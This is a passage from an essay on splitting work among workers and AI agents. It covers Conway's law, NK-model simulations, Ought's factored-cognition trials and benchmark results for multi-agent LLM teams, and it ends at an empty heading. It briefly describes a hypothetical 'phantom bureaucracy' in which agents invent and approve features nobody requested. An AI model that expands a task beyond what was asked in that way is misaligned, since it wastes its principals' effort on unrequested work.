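People in an open collaboration can coordinate through the shared product instead of talking to each other. Someone who corrects a date in an online encyclopedia article can read the rest of the article and change the other sentences that depend on the date, without contacting the people who wrote them. Most Linux developers never meet, yet in the larger of the two versions that MacCormack and colleagues studied, a change to one file could affect about 480 files on average. Conway's proof doesn't cover such cases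 because it assumes that the makers of connected parts must have negotiated.

The exception holds only if contributors can see the parts that matter to their own, understand them, and either change them or get someone else to. This access conflicts with the idea of a bounded subtask. It also conflicts with information hiding, because a programmer who can read another module may start to rely on its details.

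AI agents that share files meet some of the conditions. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded the messages and file use of agent teams in 1,902 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one job, agents held different parts of a specification and had to put it together. Requiring eight agents to coordinate through files cut the tokens they wrote by about 42%, because an agent could write something once for everyone to read. In another job, each agent wrote one or more steps in a chain of calculations. These agents already passed their work through files, so there were few messages to replace, and the same rule made eight of them write about 10% more.

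Access to the files did not ensure that the agents' work fitted together. When Destefanis and Aste gave each of eight agents one step of an invoice calculation, the team failed all ten runs. The agents disagreed about whether to round at each step or only at the end. They could use files and send messages, and they discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. The instructions for the last two steps together showed when to round, but those steps belonged to different agents. The lua failure that Lyu and colleagues reported also happened in a shared workspace, where subagents work on the same files as the main agent.

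These failures suggest that agents with shared files fit the exception only partly. An encyclopedia editor can see two sentences that contradict each other and has the authority to fix them. Subagents may be able to open every file, but each has instructions for its own piece and no particular reason to look for gaps between two other pieces. Finding those gaps takes an agent that can see the whole job, like Ju's orchestrator.

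### AI agent teams designed as organisations

Some developers copy human organisations directly. In ChatDev, a simulated software company, AI agents play chief officers, programmers, testers and designers. *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap* (2026) argues that this brings Conway's law into a setting where it need not apply. It describes a "phantom bureaucracy", in which an agent playing the product manager has no memory of the business and invents a complicated feature. The developer agent lacks the background to question the feature and builds it well, and the testing agent approves it. The scenario is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment to show how often it happens. The paper accepts that people need an interface they can understand and hold to account, but argues that the agents behind it need not be organised like a company.

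*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) separates the elements of an organisation so a designer can change one at a time. Each team has a set of roles, an AI model for each role, one method of coordination, and a list of who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. At most one role can be accountable. The agents post every intermediate message to a shared board, which gives them some of the visibility of an open collaboration.

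Other designers block communication on purpose. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) presents a system for writing documents in which a Composer drafts the text and a Corroborator checks it against the sources. A Critic judges the argument, but the software denies it access to the sources. Human organisations use similar barriers but have to trust people to respect them.

Over 474 tasks, the Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. The system completed 69% of its projects, and quality scores in those projects rose by an average of 79% over about four rounds of revision. Waites calls the case studies illustrative observations from a working system, not controlled experiments. Drafts often improve when anyone revises them four times, so these figures don't measure how much the barriers contributed. The system also drafted the paper about itself, under human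 direction. The design still makes good use of Conway's idea. If missing channels shape the result, a designer can remove a channel to get a result they want, in this case an independent opinion.

An organisation chart in a prompt may not change who communicates with whom. Destefanis and Aste told one agent in some teams that it was the coordinator, but communication did not concentrate around it, and the teams did not reliably do better. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), hubs appeared without such a label. Each of four identical agents could read only one message but could give that allowance to another agent, and most gave it away. The group used as many tokens as about 21 independent agents, twice as many as a hub designed in advance, because the agents spent effort negotiating and waiting. The two studies used different tasks and models, so they aren't directly comparable,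 but a limit on what agents can read seems to shape a team more than a job title does.

Authority may matter separately from communication. Conway linked the two because military-style organisations restrict communication to the lines of command. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) separates them by comparing flat and hierarchical teams with the same roles and communication links.

### Testing Conway's law on AI agents

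The study by Lyu and colleagues comes closest to a direct test of Conway's law, because it measures the structure of code from lone agents and from groups. They also cite an experiment by Samway and co-authors, who ran their own agent team on 200 programs and likewise found that teams split code into more files. Conway's law predicts both results.

But in the long runs, Lyu and colleagues' prompt told the main agent to give each subagent its own module, so the groups were partly following instructions. When the researchers gave a lone agent the same instruction on delta, the instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the group's lead in test scores after four hours. That result doesn't show how much of the modular structure came from the instruction. Newer models also write more files when they work alone, so a division of workers isn't the only source of modules. Conway claimed that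 the links between parts match the links between their makers, and a larger number of files is only part of that claim.

Destefanis and Aste's results suggest the reverse effect, in which the work shapes communication. They fixed the division of the work and let the agents choose whom to message. In teams of eight, agents who each held part of a specification kept up regular contact with an average of 5.5 of the seven others, compared with 3.0 for agents working on a chain of steps. This resembles Sanchez and Mahoney's claim that products design organisations. The instructions may have contributed to this difference, though, because each agent in the chain learned only which step came immediately before its own.

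They also found a lot of communication with no corresponding work. When eight agents shared a specification with only four parts, the four agents without a part sent 62% of the messages, because they had to ask the others for everything. A researcher who inferred the product's structure from the message log would wrongly place those four agents near its centre.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) proposes a broader test for organisations that employ both people and agents. It would map who talks to whom, which agents delegate to which, and which of them share context. It would then check whether delegation and shared context help explain which parts of the software change together, after accounting for human communication. The paper calls this hypothesis the "Augmented Conway Effect".

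An experiment with agents alone could come closer to testing Conway's own claim. Researchers could give the same job to many teams of the same model, say nothing about modules, and vary only who can message whom and who can see which files. Fresh agents can repeat a project as if for the first time, which people can't do. The long group runs with GPT-5.6 Sol in Lyu and colleagues' study cost about $500 each on average, so ten runs under each of two communication patterns would cost about $10,000. A boundary that appeared in the product under both patterns would be more likely to come from the problem, while one that moved when the communication pattern changed would have come from the division of the workers.

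## What goes wrong when work is cut in the wrong place

Splitting a job to match how the workers are divided does no harm if the split suits the job. If it doesn't, everyone can do their part correctly and the result can still be far worse than it could have been. This can happen with only two people and two choices.

Suppose two partners own a café that opens for lunch. One decides whether the kitchen opens in the evening, and the other decides whether the bar does. Evening customers want food and drink together, so opening only one of them means paying staff to serve almost nobody. The scores for the whole café are:

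| | Bar closed | Bar open |
|---|---|---|
| **Kitchen closed** | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **Kitchen open** | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Each partner tries a change now and then, and keeps it only if the café's score rises. If they start with lunch only, neither will find an improvement, because each change on its own lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.3. One person in charge of both choices could try all four combinations and find the one that scores 1.0.

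A different problem appears if the kitchen is open and the bar is closed. If only one partner acts, the kitchen partner can raise the score to 0.6 by closing, or the bar partner can raise it to 1.0 by opening. If both act in the same week, the kitchen closes as the bar opens, and the score stays at 0.3. The next week, both may switch back.

### Many choices and many peaks

The biologist Stuart Kauffman's *NK model* extends this to any number of choices. *N* is the number of yes-or-no choices, and *K* is the number of other choices that affect how well each one works. For every combination of a choice with the *K* others that affect it, the model draws a random number between 0 and 1, which is that choice's contribution. The score of the whole is the average contribution:

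$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(\text{choice } i \text{ and the } K \text{ choices that affect it})$$

The café has *N* = 2 and *K* = 1. Its lunch-only arrangement is a *local peak*, a combination that no single change can improve, even though a better combination exists.

When *K* is 0, nobody's choice affects anybody else's, so there is only one peak and separate workers will reach it. When *K* is *N* − 1, changing any choice redraws every contribution, so a combination's score is unrelated to the scores of its *N* neighbours. The combination is a peak if it beats them all, which has a probability of 1/(*N* + 1). With 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations, the expected number of peaks is 2<sup>*N*</sup>/(*N* + 1), which is about 93 for 10 choices and about 50,000 for 20.

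Most jobs lie between these extremes, but even a small *K*, meaning a few links per choice, can make a job hard to divide if the links are scattered across the whole job. Marengo and Dosi, in *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, generated random NK problems with 12 choices and looked for the finest division that would reach the best solution from any starting point. Even at very low values of *K*, that division put all 12 choices, or nearly all, in one group.

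### Too many modules and too few

Kauffman's links are random, but Simon expected the links in real systems to be concentrated in groups. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, built such groups into the model. Each simulated firm had 30 choices in five true modules of six, with many links inside modules and few between them. The firms' designers did not necessarily know the true modules, and divided the choices into anywhere from one to 30 groups of equal size.

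In each period, every group considered changing one of its choices, picked at random, and did so if the change would raise the group's own score. Random choices score 0.5 on average. Over 100 runs, the results after 100 periods were:

| Number of groups | Average score after 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.663 |
| 3 | Not significantly different from five groups |
| 5 (the true modules) | 0.680 |
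| 6 | Not significantly different from five groups |
| 10 and 15 | Significantly lower than five groups |
| 30 | Moving between 0.565 and 0.575 |

Having one group instead of five lowered performance by less than 0.02, but having 30 lowered it by about 0.11. The single group was slow because it tried only one change per period while the five groups tried five, but it kept improving and had reached 0.685 by period 1,000. The 30 groups stopped improving after about ten periods. Each saw only how a change affected its own choice, so it kept making changes that hurt the others, which then made changes of their own. The café partners fall into the same kind of cycle when they both act at once.

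Ethiraj and Levinthal therefore advise designers who don't know the true structure to err towards too few modules. The one exception they found was when firms improved only by copying whole modules from one another. Too many modules then did less harm than too few, because a large copied block brings bad choices along with good ones. Once firms could also make their own changes, too many modules again did more harm, and the firms with 15 or 30 groups barely improved on their starting scores.

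The simulation favors large groups in two ways. A simulated group judges a change correctly no matter how many choices it is responsible for, while a person responsible for 30 linked choices would overlook some of the effects. The simulated groups also never communicate, and communication would help small groups most. The advice therefore applies more strongly when workers cannot communicate and one of them can keep a large job in mind.

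The same trouble arose in a real project, the design of Intel's Itanium chip. According to an account by Hamilton (2001), quoted by Ethiraj and Levinthal, as many as 500 people worked on the chip in separate groups without knowing exactly how their pieces would fit together. In mid-1996, Intel put the modules together for the first time and found that the chip was too big to manufacture economically. The groups tried to shrink their modules, but the modules kept growing as the groups filled in the details. Intel solved the problem by adopting a new manufacturing process, which delayed the project by a few months.

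The engineers then tried to speed up the slowest signals crossing the chip. Many small fixes upset the timing elsewhere, and one change could disrupt the work of several hundred people. A chip's size and timing, like a program's speed, depend on the whole design, so skilled groups could improve their own modules and still leave the chip unfinished.

### When the best solution is out of reach

Work can go wrong even with the right number of modules if the wrong tasks are grouped together. Marengo and Dosi give an example with three yes-or-no choices, written as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The table ranks the eight combinations from best to worst and shows where a search ends if three people each control one choice and take turns making changes that improve the whole.

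| Starting combination | Rank | Where the search ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 010 | 2 | 010 |
| 110 | 3 | 100 or 010 |
| 011 | 4 | 010 |
| 001 | 5 | 010 |
| 000 | 6 | 100 or 010 |
| 111 | 7 | 100 or 010 |
| 101 | 8 | 100 or 010 |

Three of the eight starting points always lead to the second-best solution, and four more may do so, depending on who moves first. If one person controls the first two choices and another controls the third, every starting point can lead to the best solution, because the first person can go directly from 010 to 100. The other two ways of dividing the job into two modules pair the third choice with the first or the second, and neither helps, because a search that reaches 010 still gets stuck there.

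Some problems can't be divided successfully. Marengo and Dosi point out that if the second-best solution differs from the best in every choice, as it does for the café, the only way to get from one to the other is to change every choice at once.

In their model, workers keep a change only if it improves the whole, so a finely divided organisation never gets worse, unlike the 30 groups, but it does get stuck. On a problem with 12 choices that could not be divided, 12 separate searchers quickly took the lead and held it through the first 180 steps. They then stopped at a local peak, while a single searcher with all 12 choices found the best solution after more than 3,000 steps. A manager who compared the two early on would have picked the division that could never reach the best solution. Marengo and Dosi expect strong competition to favour such divisions for the same reason.

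Stopping at a good solution can still be sensible. Removing one choice from the largest group roughly halves the expected search time, and an organisation that accepts the second-best or tenth-best solution can use smaller groups. Someone choosing between 20 adequate slogans for a poster doesn't need the perfect one. But someone who wants the best result has to keep more of the job together.

Marengo and Dosi also found that frequent change favours organisations that don't divide the work, even when the problem divides perfectly. In their simulations, the ranking of solutions changed at regular intervals. A change can leave an organisation with a very bad solution, and an organisation that can alter everything at once is more likely to find a large improvement. This goes against the usual view that modules help people adapt. However, the model leaves out the time and money needed to test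 a complete redesign, so it is a better guide for a short program than for an aircraft.

### 115,975 ways to group ten tasks

A planner can't find the right way to divide the work by trying every option. Ten tasks can be grouped in 115,975 ways, from one group of ten to ten groups of one. Testing one grouping a day would take more than 300 years. Twenty tasks have about 52 trillion groupings.

A dependency matrix avoids most of this search, but only for a planner who already knows the links between parts of the work. Marengo and Dosi's procedure for finding a perfect division starts with a ranking of every possible solution, and anyone who has that ranking already knows the answer. They conclude that finding the best division is harder than solving the problem. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite a similar result by Schaefer, which makes it unlikely that a firm could find the best modules for a complex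 product.

These results concern the best division, which a planner may not need. In the simulation, three or six groups did about as well as the true five, so a small mistake in the number of modules did little harm. The serious mistakes were dividing far too finely and separating two choices that had to change together. A planner can often avoid both by starting with larger pieces and splitting one only after seeing that its parts are separate.

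### The most useful inventions are partly modular

Evidence from patents suggests that designers who look only for work with no interdependence, which can be divided anywhere, would miss some of the most valuable work. Fleming and Sorenson (2001) studied how the interdependence of an invention's components related to its usefulness, measured by how often later patents cited it. Ethiraj and Levinthal summarise the result as showing that intermediate levels of modularity tended to produce the most useful inventions.

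This fits the NK model. Components that don't affect one another are easy to combine, but the combination offers little more than the components do separately. When they all affect one another, inventors face so many local peaks that they rarely find a good one. *Industries' Potential for Interdependency and Profitability* reports that firms' profitability similarly rises with interdependence and then falls. Its measure of interdependence is based on how often inventions in more than 1.93 million American patents use the same pieces of knowledge together.

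Both results are associations, and citations measure an invention's influence on later inventors better than its value to the public. The interdependence is between technical components, not people's tasks. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that the work easiest to hand out is also the most valuable.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

The simulated workers follow simple rules and never explain anything to each other, so people may do better than they do. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested people directly. It wanted to know whether workers who "don't know the big picture" (Ought, 2018) could answer a hard question by completing enough small, bounded subtasks. It called the idea of splitting difficult thinking in this way *factored cognition*.

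In one of Ought's first trials, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that need a computer program (Goldhaber and Evans, *solving math problems by relay*). Each person had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the unfinished code to someone who had seen neither. Ought (2018) did not tell people how to divide the work, because it wanted to see what strategies they would invent.

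The volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, while one volunteer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The comparison is slightly unfair to the relay, since 15 of the puzzles had five players or fewer and so received less than an hour's work. Goldhaber and Evans say that working by relay was probably less efficient, but they did not run a rigorous comparison. They could not tell whether the puzzles, the teams or the software caused the poor results.

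Reading took up much of the time. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole ten minutes finding out what others had tried. If a puzzle needs 40 minutes of useful work and each player spends six of their ten minutes reading, finishing it takes ten players and 100 minutes in total. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, the puzzle never gets finished because players have no time left to work on it.

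The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Faults in the code were harder to isolate. In the longest relay, 41 people worked on one puzzle and made substantial progress, but a mistake in a single line was still there at the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, which was hard to do in ten minutes.

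### Judges who saw one step of an argument

Ought then ran trials in which the software kept participants from seeing the whole task. At first, participants divided a task, delegated the parts and combined the answers. According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), any task of interesting complexity needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. From March 2019, Ought had participants divide the work of checking an answer instead, since checking an answer is often easier than producing one.

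In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of a music album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one answered honestly while the other tried to make the judge accept a wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each pair of replies went to another judge with the same limits, who could also ask questions.

These trees also grew too large. In one, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without reaching an answer. Even skilled participants made avoidable mistakes, so Ought began giving the same subtask to several people and taking a vote. It acknowledged it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

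Ought (2020) tried a simpler version with Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a review, made a claim about it and supported the claim with quotations, sometimes through intermediate claims. A second expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. If the judges as a group rejected any step, the whole claim counted as false.

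| What the judges had | Accuracy on 49 claims |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| Intermediate claims and quotations, about four steps in all | 69% |

Calling every claim false would have scored 51%. Ought also chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates separately for each row, after seeing the results. With another rule, the 69% fell to 59%. The experiment gives some evidence that people who see only fragments can catch a bad argument, but it is too small to show that more steps help.

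When every step must pass, a single wrongly rejected step is enough to reject a true claim. If a true claim has four steps, and judges accept each one nine times in ten, independently, only about 66% of such claims are accepted. In the last row of the table, the judges accepted only ten of the 24 true claims.

The mistakes in the other direction show what a small piece can leave out. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The judges saw quotations from the review that called the characters "kids" and "brats", which made the claim seem likely. The rest of the review showed that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation showed this. Ought describes such claims as more than 60% likely given the quotation and less than 10% likely given the whole text.

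Judges also failed to notice missing evidence. Under the rule that Ought used to study errors, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight they overlooked a part that had no supporting evidence. The second expert often couldn't point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

A better argument may not make up for the missing text. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people hired online had limited time with a passage, and reading counter-arguments did not improve their answers to hard questions about it.

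### Crowds with fixed and changeable plans

Crowdworkers do succeed at some divided work. Bernstein and colleagues built *Soylent* (2010), a word processor through which writers could hire them to shorten text. In a sequence the researchers called Find-Fix-Verify, some workers marked passages that could be shorter, others rewrote them, and a third group voted on the rewrites. The sequence suits the job because a reader can usually tell whether a shorter sentence keeps its meaning without knowing the document's purpose.

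Fixed sequences work less well for open-ended projects. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) studied crowd teams that followed set workflows to build web software. The workflows helped people coordinate but often stopped them from changing the plan when the work didn't go as the planner expected. They argued that complex work always needs such changes, so a more detailed workflow would not solve the problem. For example, a designer might discover halfway through that a page needs information nobody has arranged to collect. If the workflow has no step for going back, the designer has to finish the page without it.

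Some of the same researchers tried a different arrangement in *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017). They hired crowdworkers into temporary organisations with roles, teams and a hierarchy, and let them propose changes to the tasks and the structure during the project. These organisations completed a software project, a product design and a game. But the researchers did not run matching teams with a fixed structure, so the roles and the hierarchy may have helped as much as the freedom to change them.

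### What a more capable worker would fix

These failures have four causes: the worker lacks skill, lacks context, was given a badly chosen piece of the work, or isn't allowed to change how the work is divided. The experiments with people didn't separate these causes. For example, a relay player who missed the faulty line had too little time to understand the program, but a better programmer might have found it anyway.

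A more capable worker would avoid most failures of skill. Ten minutes was a severe limit for a person, but an AI system can read ten pages of notes in seconds. The relay's result, four puzzles solved out of 40, is therefore weak evidence of how well AI systems can work in turns. Better judges would also make fewer careless mistakes, so fewer true claims would fail because of one bad step.

Ability helps less when context is missing. A careful judge would notice that "kids" might mean adults and be less confident, and a judge who had seen the film might know the answer. But even a more capable judge can't see the rest of the review, just as Ju's agents couldn't see one another's budget claims. To get the missing context, the worker has to ask, and someone has to be available to answer.

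A bad division is harder still, although ability sometimes helps. Suppose the kitchen partner knows all four of the café's scores and thinks the bar will open with probability *p*. Opening the kitchen has an expected score of 0.3 + 0.7*p*, and keeping it closed has 0.6 − 0.3*p*, so opening is better if *p* is above 0.3. Two partners who can work this out, and trust each other to do so, might reach 1.0 without talking. But each then has to think about the whole café, which a bounded subtask is supposed to make unnecessary. In Ethiraj and Levinthal's 30 groups, nobody has the table of scores. More skilful workers there would find changes that suit their own piece more quickly, and might disrupt the others more often.

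To revise how work is divided, a worker needs both permission and an understanding of the work. A very capable worker may be the first to see that two tasks belong together, but can't combine them without permission. The relay players were free to reorganise the work however they liked, but many didn't have time to understand it well enough to do so.

For people who want AI systems to do only bounded subtasks, this right is the hardest of the four to grant. A system that can redraw the boundaries, like Ju's orchestrator, no longer has a bounded task. It is safer to let the system report that its subtask is badly cut and propose a change, and have a person decide. That person has to understand the job well enough to judge the proposal.

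## Splitting work among AI agents: measured gains and losses

The relay players in Ought's trials spent much of their ten minutes reading what others had left. An AI agent does similar reading before every action, because a language model chooses its next action from its *context*, meaning its instructions and the record of what has happened so far. This record gets longer as the work goes on. A subagent that starts with an empty record has less to read, but it may lack something it needs. Several groups of researchers have given the same jobs to a single agent and to a team and compared the results.

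### Bridges between steps

In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of when a job can be divided between agents. They draw a finished job as a graph with a point for each step. An arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one if deleting the earlier step from the agent's record would have made the later action significantly worse. A *bridge edge* is an arrow whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected parts.

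Suppose an agent has to choose a flight and then write to a friend who will meet the plane. The steps of comparing flights depend on one another, and so do the steps of writing the message, but the only link between the two groups is the arrival time, so that link is a bridge. If the message also needs the luggage allowance, which the agent found in a different step, neither link is a bridge, because removing one still leaves the groups connected by the other. The definition is therefore stricter than Simon's near-decomposability, even though passing on two facts takes hardly more work than passing on one.

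Splitting a job between agents reduces rereading because each agent carries less of the record forward. Suppose a job has ten steps, and each adds the same amount to the record. The first step has nothing to reread, the second rereads one earlier step, and so on up to nine, for a total of 45. Now suppose the last five steps depend on only one result from the first five, and a second agent takes over after step five. Within each half, the agent rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 steps. If the second agent needs the result from the first half straight away, it also rereads that result at each of its five steps, which adds 5. The total is then 25.

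Yuan and colleagues prove that this works in general. If *S* is a job, and a single bridge divides it into an earlier part *L* and a later part *R*, then

$$C(L)+C(R)\le C(S)$$

where *C* is the context cost. A single agent carries every step of *L* through the whole of *R*, while the second agent carries only the step at the start of the bridge. Dividing again at further bridges can't raise the cost either.

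The proof leaves out some of the overhead of a real division. If the second agent needs background as long as four steps, and carries it through its five steps, the total is back to 45. The proof also doesn't account for a single agent's ability to save context by summarising its record as it goes.

A larger difficulty is that nobody knows where the bridges are until the job is over, because the graph describes steps that an agent has already taken. It can show where somebody should have divided the work, but anyone who divides it beforehand has to guess. Marengo and Dosi found the same problem with their procedure for perfect divisions.

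In SAIGE, Yuan and colleagues' own method, the agent estimates at each step of the job which later steps will need the result. If only one will, and the link looks like a bridge, the agent starts a subagent for the work on the other side and waits for it to finish. Agents store their results, and others fetch them only when they need them.

### Coding loses, research gains

They compared SAIGE with a single agent and with three existing methods for running teams. Every method could use at most four agents, and subagents could not start subagents of their own. The scores, out of 100, were:

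| Benchmark and model | One agent | Three generic team methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Pro** | | | |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 (command-line jobs) | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| NL2Repo (writing a whole program from a description) | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II (research reports) | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay (everyday tasks) | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |
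| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | | | |
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | 77.1 | 69.1 to 73.1 | 75.1 |
| NL2Repo | 54.1 | 45.4 to 52.3 | 53.3 |
| Deep Research Bench II | 52.8 | 50.9 to 54.2 | 55.7 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | 62.3 | 62.8 to 67.2 | 74.4 |

With both models, the generic teams did worse than a single agent on the two kinds of programming work, but most of the teams did better on research and everyday tasks. SAIGE gained the most on tasks where dividing the work helped, and lost little on the others.

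Yuan and colleagues explain this by the number of bridges. In their sample run from Terminal Bench, many steps depended on much earlier ones, while in the run from AgentIF-OneDay, most depended only on the step before. This fits the scores, but they show the dependencies between steps for only one run from each benchmark.

The context savings were much smaller than the ten-step example suggests. On the research and everyday tasks, SAIGE read only 2% to 5% fewer tokens than the single agent, and on the research reports it wrote nearly three times as many. The higher scores may have more to do with how a long record affects an agent's judgement. On these tasks, single agents often lost track of the work and stopped before finishing.

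A wrong guess about the links between subtasks can leave agents stuck as well as waste tokens. In one Terminal Bench job, agents had to build the game Doom to run on a simulated processor. The team's plan missed the link between the simulator's memory layout and the build settings. One agent kept changing settings that weren't the problem, while another kept rebuilding and testing the game. Neither had the information needed to end the cycle.

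### The same pattern across nine models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a wider comparison. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, for 260 combinations of model, benchmark and working arrangement. One arrangement was a single agent. The other four were teams:

- Independent agents worked apart, and the system joined their outputs without checking them.
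- Centralised teams had an orchestrator that assigned the work and reviewed it.
- Decentralised teams had no orchestrator, and the agents debated with one another.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct contact between agents.

All of them used the same tools and instructions, and the agents in a team shared roughly as many working rounds in total as a single agent had.

| Benchmark | One agent's average score | Change with a team, worst to best |
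|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (a junior analyst's questions) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (making objects in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

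The changes are relative, so the best result on Finance-Agent was a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the worst on PlanCraft was a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all benchmarks and teams was −0.3%. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences on them mean little.

Individual runs show why the extremes differ so much. Making a wall in PlanCraft was a short sequence that gained nothing from extra workers. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Work on a finance question was close to Thompson's pooled interdependence. One agent could read the news and regulations, another the company's filings, and a third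 could assess the effect on the company's operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings.

The shared budget may have made the losses larger, since every message used up effort that could have gone into the task. Someone who divides work for safety might accept a larger budget, but Kim and colleagues' results don't show how much of the loss that would recover.

They also offer a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. That figure is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from dividing one estimated coefficient, 0.040, by another, 0.236, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The rule also doesn't fit Yuan and colleagues' results, in which SAIGE added 12 points on AgentIF-OneDay with a model that already scored 62 alone.

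By another of their measures, independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures need care because the measure uses the tokens in each run to estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures. When Kim and colleagues compared the share of tasks that failed, the ratios for teams were only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Splitting the work produced a large gain in one test of phone software. In *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses five agents to operate Android phones, including one that plans, one that tracks progress and one that decides what to do next. It completed 79.4% of 90 tasks. The same system with one agent in place of the five completed 53.3%, and a plain single agent completed 41.7%. The five-agent system took about twice as long per task as the plain agent.

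Several of these researchers work for Minitap, which makes the system, and they built the single agents. They note that a single model trained by others for phone control reportedly scored 80.2% on the full benchmark, close to the 83.2% scored by this version of the five-agent system. Dividing the work may therefore have made up for training that the general-purpose model lacked.

The division also left the deciding role as hard as before. Success stayed at 79.4% when the researchers gave a much weaker model every other role, but fell to 10.0% when that model did the deciding too.

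### Four agents or eight

Adding agents beyond the number of separate pieces tends to make results worse. Yuan and colleagues varied SAIGE's limit on the number of agents on AgentIF-OneDay, where jobs had an average of 2.82 bridges. Removing that many bridges from a connected graph leaves 3.82 pieces. The score rose from 62.5 with two agents to 71.8 with four, then fell to 64.0 with six, while the number of tokens read nearly doubled between four and six. Letting subagents start their own subagents also lowered the score. On the research reports, four agents again scored highest, while six scored lower and read more than twice as many tokens.

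*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in building applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, although the team's total kept rising as agents were added. This result does not show which team size produces the best application.

### Two agents, one piece of code

Subtasks that are described separately can also require changes to the same few lines of code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 652 programming tasks, each of which involves adding two compatible features to an existing program. In about three-quarters of the tasks, the researchers' own solutions for the two features conflicted when merged without adjustment. Two agents each took one feature, worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other. The researchers then merged the agents' changes and tested both features.

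With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent building both features. Across all five models tested, the average drop was 30%.

Agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages to each other, which reduced the number of conflicting edits but made no significant difference to the success rate. The agents were fairly good at agreeing who would change which lines. In one case, they did this correctly but still failed because they never discussed what values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures and found that the most common cause, at 42%, was that one agent had clearly explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if it hadn't.

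In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each agent adds a feature that has to work. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, success would fall only to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. Interference between agents would then account for the rest of the decline.

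CooperBench's tasks divided the work through code that both agents had to change, which Parnas would have advised against. The agents also couldn't see each other's copies of the code, so neither could check the other's claims to have added something. The benchmark is good evidence about agents working under these conditions, at least for models from 2025, but it doesn't show that agents fail whenever they work in pairs.

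Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had made a similar complaint in June 2025, in a post titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. In its example, agents split the work of building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent makes a background that looks like a different game, another makes a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them. Cognition argued that every action contains unstated decisions, so agents that can't see one another's full record will make conflicting ones. It recommended a single agent that works through the job in order.

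Anthropic published what looked like the opposite view in the same month. It described a research system in which a lead agent sends subagents to search different parts of a question at the same time, and reported that the system did better than a single agent on Anthropic's own tests. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the system used 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. This figure does not compare the system with a single agent doing the same research.

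Cognition and Anthropic disagreed less than the title of Cognition's post suggests. Anthropic also warned that teams of agents are a poor fit for jobs whose parts depend heavily on one another, and it thought coding had fewer separable parts than research. Cognition was mainly concerned with agents that write things, and two edits to the same program can contradict each other. Anthropic's subagents mostly looked things up, and the results of separate searches usually add to each other. The later scores for coding and research support both companies on this point.

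### A million steps without a mistake

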